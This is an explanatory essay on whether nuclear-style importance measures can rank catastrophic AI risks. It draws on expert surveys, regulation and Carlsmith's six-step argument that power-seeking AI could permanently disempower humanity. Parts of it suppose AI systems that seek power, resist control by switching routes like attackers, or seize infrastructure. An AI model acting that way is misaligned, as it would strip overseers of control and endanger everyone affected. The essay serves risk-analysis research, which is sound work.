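Most large AI developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Sixteen of these developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks that set out their thresholds. For example, if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of skill at hacking, the company must apply the matching precautions. Jackson and colleagues write that these thresholds are mostly qualitative. They give the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, a phrase they think identifies a real concern but is too vague to enforce consistently.

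A capability threshold separates capabilities that need extra safeguards from those that don't, but it does not rank them by how much they contribute to risk. It can also miss combinations, since, as Murray and colleagues point out, a capability may be of little concern by itself but dangerous together with another. They also object that a company can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk if it never measures the risk.

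Some developers also rate risk in words. In the system cards it publishes about its models, Anthropic rated overall alignment risk as "very low" in July 2026 and misalignment risk as "low" in September. Without probabilities, readers can't tell whether the second risk is two or a hundred times as large as the first, or whether both ratings refer to the same thing. A single rating of the total risk also doesn't rank the pathways that contribute to it.

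The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further, at least on paper. Signatories that develop the most advanced models agree to model and estimate systemic risks. Measure 3.3 of the Code calls for "state of the art" modelling, but Jackson and colleagues note that the Code does not define the term and experts have not agreed on what it means. Developers can therefore choose their own way of ranking contributors to risk, or not rank them.

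California's SB 53 is more specific about severity. Jackson and colleagues summarise its definition of a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Developers of frontier models must set thresholds for such risks, assess the risks, and publish their assessments and mitigation plans. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms and report critical safety incidents.

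SB 53's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion both fall in the second-lowest of the six severity levels used by Wisakanto and colleagues. Its definition therefore covers everything from a disaster the size of a plane crash to the death of most of humanity. The definition determines which risks a developer has to assess, but not which to prioritize.

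## Can importance measures rank catastrophic AI risks?

Relative measures divide by the total risk, so their usefulness for AI depends partly on how large that total is. Analysts have no failure records from which to calculate it, so they rely on opinion surveys.

Some of the latest estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026. The institute asked AI experts for the probability, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. It was 10% if progress is so rapid that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

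AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks them for the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, with no date attached. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, based on 1,580 researchers who answered in December 2024. The median had been 5% a year earlier. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the answers runs from 1% to 25%. Only about 10% of the researchers invited took part, and AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies. The answers also depend on the wording of the question. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group assigns versions at random, and in 2023 the median was 5% for some versions and 10% for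 others.

Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a smaller poll, in which a newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about a similar outcome before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60% to 80%, others called it low, and a third group said nobody knows enough to give a number.

The same disagreement appeared in a forecasting tournament held from June to October 2022. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament, which brought together experts on various catastrophic risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports the median forecasts. The superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of extinction, while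 the AI experts gave 12% and 3%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up in 2023, for which the organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI to try to find out why they disagreed.

The total risk therefore may not be small. Even the superforecasters' 0.38%, spread evenly over the rest of the century, is about 1 in 20,000 per year. That is roughly the median core damage frequency of an operating American reactor, but the outcome is human extinction instead of a damaged core. The 10% from the 2026 survey is about 1 in 750 per year. In a very safe reactor, a contributor can dominate a total that hardly matters. On these estimates, AI risk doesn't have that problem, but a large total causes different ones.

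### Six steps in a row

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divides one argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. The steps concern highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps are true.

| Step | Probability | FV | RAW | Birnbaum (percentage points) |
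|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 1 | 1.54 | 7.9 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 1 | 1.25 | 6.4 |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 1 | 2.50 | 12.8 |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 1 | 1.54 | 7.9 |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 1 | 2.50 | 12.8 |
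| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 1 | 1.05 | 5.4 |

Multiplying the probabilities gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to about 5%. He calls the estimate subjective and highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

The six steps form a single minimal cut set, because the catastrophe in this argument needs all of them. Every step has an FV of 1, so FV can't rank them. RRW always gives the same order as FV, and here it is infinite for every step. RAW and Birnbaum importance produce an order, but in a single chain RAW is 1/p, where p is the step's probability, and Birnbaum importance is the total probability divided by p. Both rank the steps from least to most likely, which a reader could already see from the probabilities.

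RAW still helps show how the estimate could change. Carlsmith's estimate rose from 5.1% to more than 10%. Making either step 1 or step 4 alone certain would raise the total only to 7.9%, so if the structure of the argument stayed the same, Carlsmith must have become more pessimistic about step 3, step 5 or several steps at once.

The scores are little help in deciding where to intervene, a question Carlsmith explicitly leaves aside. Halving any of the six probabilities would halve the total. A government might find it easier to weaken the incentives in step 2, and a research laboratory might find it easier to work on step 3. As at a reactor, the choice also depends on cost.

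FV distinguishes between steps once there is another route to the same outcome. Suppose we add an invented route in which people cause a catastrophe by deliberately misusing these systems. This route needs steps 1 and 2, then a serious attempt (10%) and a failure of society's defences (20%), and it adds about 1 percentage point to the total risk. Steps 1 and 2 keep an FV of 1, steps 3 to 6 fall to about 0.83, and the two new steps have an FV of about 0.17. These values reflect the fact that slowing development would affect both routes, while making the systems less inclined to seek power would affect only one.

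The arithmetic that works for reactors becomes unreliable, however, when probabilities are large. If two independent routes each have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 51%, not the 60% given by adding them, because both may occur. Each route has an FV of 59%, but eliminating it would remove only 41% of the risk, which is its criticality importance. The choice between the two measures therefore matters here, although it makes little difference for most reactor equipment.

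Overlap is also a problem when experts rate the risks directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe in 2025–2030 if nothing special is done about them. A catastrophe could be, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If these risks were separate and independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts gave at most a 25% chance by 2031 of a milder event, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

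The panels may disagree, but the categories also overlap. The five risks that the Delphi experts expected to be most severe include dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks. A race between companies could produce a dangerous capability that someone then uses as a weapon, and that one catastrophe would fall into all three categories. The ratings show what worries experts most, but they are not shares of a total risk.

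### The ceiling on RAW

A probability can't exceed 1, so RAW can't exceed 1 divided by the base risk.

| Base risk | Highest possible RAW |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.38% | 263 |
| 5% | 20 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 62% | 1.6 |

At a typical reactor, the ceiling on RAW is too high to matter. At Carlsmith's 5%, no event can have a RAW above about 20, so the traditional cut-off for common-cause failures would be almost impossible to reach. The last row is the median expert's probability, in the Forecasting Research Institute survey, that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%. With a total that high, no event can double the risk, so a RAW cut-off of 2 would class every contributor as insignificant.

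The cut-off also means something different in a chain. For a reactor component, a RAW above 2 indicates that little protection is left if the component fails. In Carlsmith's chain, a step has a RAW above 2 if its probability is below 50%. The cut-off therefore selects steps 3 and 5 because he thought they were the least likely, although step 1 is just as necessary.

Whether a step counts as significant also depends on how finely the author divides the argument. If an argument with a total probability of 5% has four equally likely steps, each has a probability of 47% and a RAW of 2.1, so all four are significant. If the author divides the same argument into six equally likely steps, each has a probability of 61% and a RAW of 1.65, so none are. Reactor analysts face a similar problem when a model splits one component's failures into several events, but a valve has physical boundaries, while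 the author chooses where each step of an argument begins and ends.

A user who wants a cut-off would do better to use the conditional risk itself. If step 3 were certain, for instance, Carlsmith's total would be 12.8%, which a reader can compare directly with the level of risk they consider tolerable.

### Ord's risk factors

Some important influences on the risk are not steps. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord introduced the term "existential risk factor" for them. The encyclopedia entry *Existential risk factor* defines such a factor as something that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and an existential security factor as something that decreases it. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and Carlsmith uses the same definition. For example, a war between major powers might not itself destroy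 humanity, but it could push governments to deploy AI systems they would otherwise have tested for longer.

The definition gives only the direction of the effect. To rank risk factors, an analyst also has to measure the size of the effect, as either the difference or the ratio between the risk with the factor and the risk without it. The difference corresponds to Birnbaum importance. The Forecasting Research Institute survey provides a rough example, with rapid AI progress as the factor.

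| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 |

Rapid progress matters most in the next few years when judged by the ratio, but over the whole century when judged by the difference. Someone who used only the ratio to compare rapid progress with another risk factor could rank a factor that multiplies a tiny risk above one that adds much more danger.

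The ratio in the table is also not RAW, because RAW divides by a base risk that already includes the chance that the factor will be present. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities and rapid progress had a 30% chance, the base risk by 2100 would be 4.4% and the RAW 2.3. If rapid progress had a 60% chance, the base risk would be 6.8% and the RAW 1.5. RAW therefore makes a factor look less important as it becomes more likely, even though its presence still adds 8 percentage points to the risk.

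These numbers are what experts expect in each world, which is not quite the same as the effect of speeding up AI. A world with rapid progress might also have more investment or weaker regulation, which could account for some of the extra risk. The institute claims only to have partially identified the risk that rapid progress adds.

A risk factor can also affect many steps at once. Carlsmith discusses competition both as a reason to deploy unsafe systems and as an obstacle to correcting them later. If competition between companies multiplied the probabilities in his table for steps 2, 4 and 5 by 1.1 each, the total would rise from 5.1% to 6.8%. But competition has no row in the table, so it has no FV or RAW. To rank it, an analyst has to add it to the model and specify how it affects each step.

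AI may be a risk factor for other hazards, which complicates any comparison between them. In the 2026 survey, the median expert attributed about 67% of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers would remain substantial. The share of risk each forecaster assigned to AI therefore depended partly on how they would classify cases such as a pandemic that someone started with AI's help.

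### Correlated capabilities

In a workshop paper that drew on a meeting of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues point out that most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection.

Suppose an attack needs two abilities, and the next generation of AI has a 20% chance of having each one. If the abilities are independent, the chance of having both is 4%. If an AI with one ability has an 80% chance of having the other, the chance of having both is 16%, four times as high.

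The RAW of writing malware then depends on where the malware comes from. If a test shows that the AI can write malware, the chance that it can also avoid detection rises to 80%, so the RAW is 5. If attackers instead buy malware from another source, the AI is no more likely to avoid detection than before, so the risk is 20% and the RAW is 1.25. A pump that failed a test for an unknown reason differs in the same way from one that technicians took out of service for maintenance.

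Modelling the correlations takes a lot of work. Five inputs have 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten inputs have 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that the correlations can be so uncertain that adding them defeats the purpose, and they see this as a strong reason to keep models small.

Carlsmith does not assume that the steps are independent, because he estimates each probability as if the earlier steps had already happened. This works only if the person giving the numbers can really imagine those earlier steps as true. He acknowledges the worry that people find this hard and may therefore set the later probabilities too low. Raising steps 2 to 5 by 10 percentage points each would double the total to 10.4%. Steps 3 and 5 would still rank first, but their RAW would fall to exactly 2, so no step would exceed the cut-off.

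### Opponents who change route

Attackers look for another way in when one is blocked, and an AI system that resists control might do the same. A reactor's pumps don't adapt in this way when an engineer repairs a valve. Carlsmith contrasts AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't "*trying* to not get cleaned up".

Suppose that attackers can choose among three routes, with chances of success of 10%, 8% and 2%, and always take the best one available. A model based on past attacks contains only the first route, which therefore has an FV of 1, meaning that closing it would eliminate all the modelled risk. But closing it reduces the actual risk by only a fifth, from 10% to 8%, because the attackers switch to the second route. Closing the second route as well, which had no score in the model, reduces the risk to 2%.

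Analysts can correct for this by recalculating the risk after letting the attackers choose again, but this requires knowing what attackers could do as well as what they have done. Jackson and colleagues say that analysts could build defenders' and attackers' responses into the model, simulate the individual actors, or keep a static model and replace it often. The first option adds many uncertain inputs. The last requires people to keep updating the model, and participants in the workshop worried that the field had too few resources to keep up.

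People also respond to danger, so a high RAW can overstate a failure's importance. Carlsmith expects that if AI systems stole money or seized control of infrastructure, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or agree on bans. He notes that nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before 10% of humanity died. An analyst who sets an early failure to certain and leaves everything else unchanged would miss this response. Carlsmith includes the chance of correction in step 5, and it is one reason that step is uncertain.

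### Missing scenarios and missing outcomes

Carlsmith's 5% covers one kind of catastrophe, and he says there are many other ways to be worried about AI. If other kinds of catastrophe add 5 percentage points to the total risk and share none of his steps, every step's FV falls from 1 to about 0.51, and the RAW of steps 3 and 5 falls from 2.5 to about 1.8. Birnbaum importance does not change, as with the earthquakes missing from the reactor model.

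Jackson and colleagues think that many current AI risk models may in effect give lower bounds on the risk, because analysts can model only a few scenarios and have no objective test of whether they have modelled enough. Even cybersecurity's well-developed catalogue of attackers' methods is incomplete, and loss of control over AI has no comparable history to draw on.

Analysts also can't check the results against past catastrophes, as insurers check a flood model against flood records. Even for ordinary cyber attacks, reports often don't mention whether the attackers used AI. As more attackers adopt it, analysts will find it harder to tell what would have happened without it.

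*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 repost of a 2024 essay, concludes that these probabilities are guesses that look more rigorous than they are. It accepts that forecasting is useful in general, and one of its authors advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. It objects that estimates of existential risk from AI do not come from a validated model, so a policymaker who acts on them can't justify the decision to the public.

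The objection is strong against quoting a bare 5% or 10% as a reason for policy, but weaker against showing the steps behind the number. Carlsmith wrote that his main hope was to set out the arguments so that people could debate them productively, and someone who rejects his total can at least say which step is wrong. But the total is still a guess, because it is calculated from six guessed probabilities.

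Researchers can test some of the steps separately. In an uplift study, for instance, they give novice hackers unrestricted access to an AI model and measure how much this improves their performance on a set task. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing such results with the figure used in the risk model. The comparison could correct the estimate for one step, but it wouldn't show that the other estimates are right.

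### Agreement on the order

The most hopeful argument for ranking AI risks is that people may agree on the order without agreeing on the numbers. Jackson and colleagues write that two models could give very different annual losses but the same ranking of interventions by value, with A above B and B above C. They consider this a good sign and think agreement between models may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy.

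This is enough for some decisions. Suppose that under one model, A is expected to prevent $200 million of losses a year and B $50 million, while under another the figures are $5 billion and $2 billion. If A and B cost the same and a government can afford only one, it should choose A whichever model is right. But if A costs $500 million a year, it is worth the cost only under the second model. And if B costs a third as much as A, then A prevents more losses per dollar under the first model, but B does under the second.

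For the same reason, Jackson and colleagues argue that the evidence a model needs depends on its use. Enforcing a risk threshold may require cautious assumptions and an upper bound, because a model that leaves out scenarios could make a dangerous system appear safe. They think a lower bound or a rough indication of direction may be enough for choosing which protections to work on first.

Even if one risk is at least 3% and another is at least 1%, the second could still be larger. The order of these lower bounds is informative only if the analysts have probably missed a similar proportion of each risk, or if the gap between the bounds is too large for the missed risk to reverse the order. Either condition is more plausible when comparing two kinds of cyber attack than when comparing a cyber attack with loss of control, because the models of cyber attacks and loss of control are incomplete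 to very different degrees.

Analysts can also check whether the factors within one model stay in the same order when they recalculate the Shapley values with different experts' estimates, as Jackson and colleagues mention. In this invented example, three experts estimate how much AI would multiply each factor in a cyber attack, and the shares are calculated with SaferAI's formula.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
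|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | ×2 (31%) | ×1.5 (34%) | ×5 (52%) |
| Probability of success | ×4 (61%) | ×2 (58%) | ×3 (35%) |
| Damage per attack | ×1.2 (8%) | ×1.1 (8%) | ×1.5 (13%) |
| Total loss | ×9.6 | ×3.3 | ×22.5 |

The experts' totals differ almost sevenfold, but all three rank damage last. The order of the other two factors varies because the third expert expects AI to attract many more attackers. An analyst could reasonably give damage less attention and ask the experts to discuss the number of attackers again.

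According to Jackson and colleagues, a stable order indicates that a model is at least internally coherent, not that it represents the real world accurately. Sometimes the order is stable only because of how the analyst built the model. For example, each of Carlsmith's six steps has an FV of 1 whether the total risk is estimated at 0.1% or 50%, so repeating the calculation with different experts' estimates would teach us nothing about AI. Similarly, changing the multipliers in the table above could not reveal a factor that the analyst had forgotten.

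Agreement can also come from a shared source. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put a question from the survey of AI researchers to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their 10% matches the researchers' latest median, but Kauk writes that the answers are not independent judgments and probably echo the models' training data, including published polls of experts. Language models could agree on a ranking for the same reason if analysts used several of them in place of human experts. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI systems to estimate the risks of AI is somewhat circular.

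They recommend using several models with different structures, and note that weather forecasters already combine models this way. Forecasters see the next day's weather, so they can give more weight to the models that have predicted best. AI analysts have no outcomes on which to base such weights, but they can still have separate groups build models from different data and with different steps, and then compare the rankings. If the rankings differ, the analysts can trace the difference to the assumptions that caused it, which Jackson and colleagues consider informative in itself.
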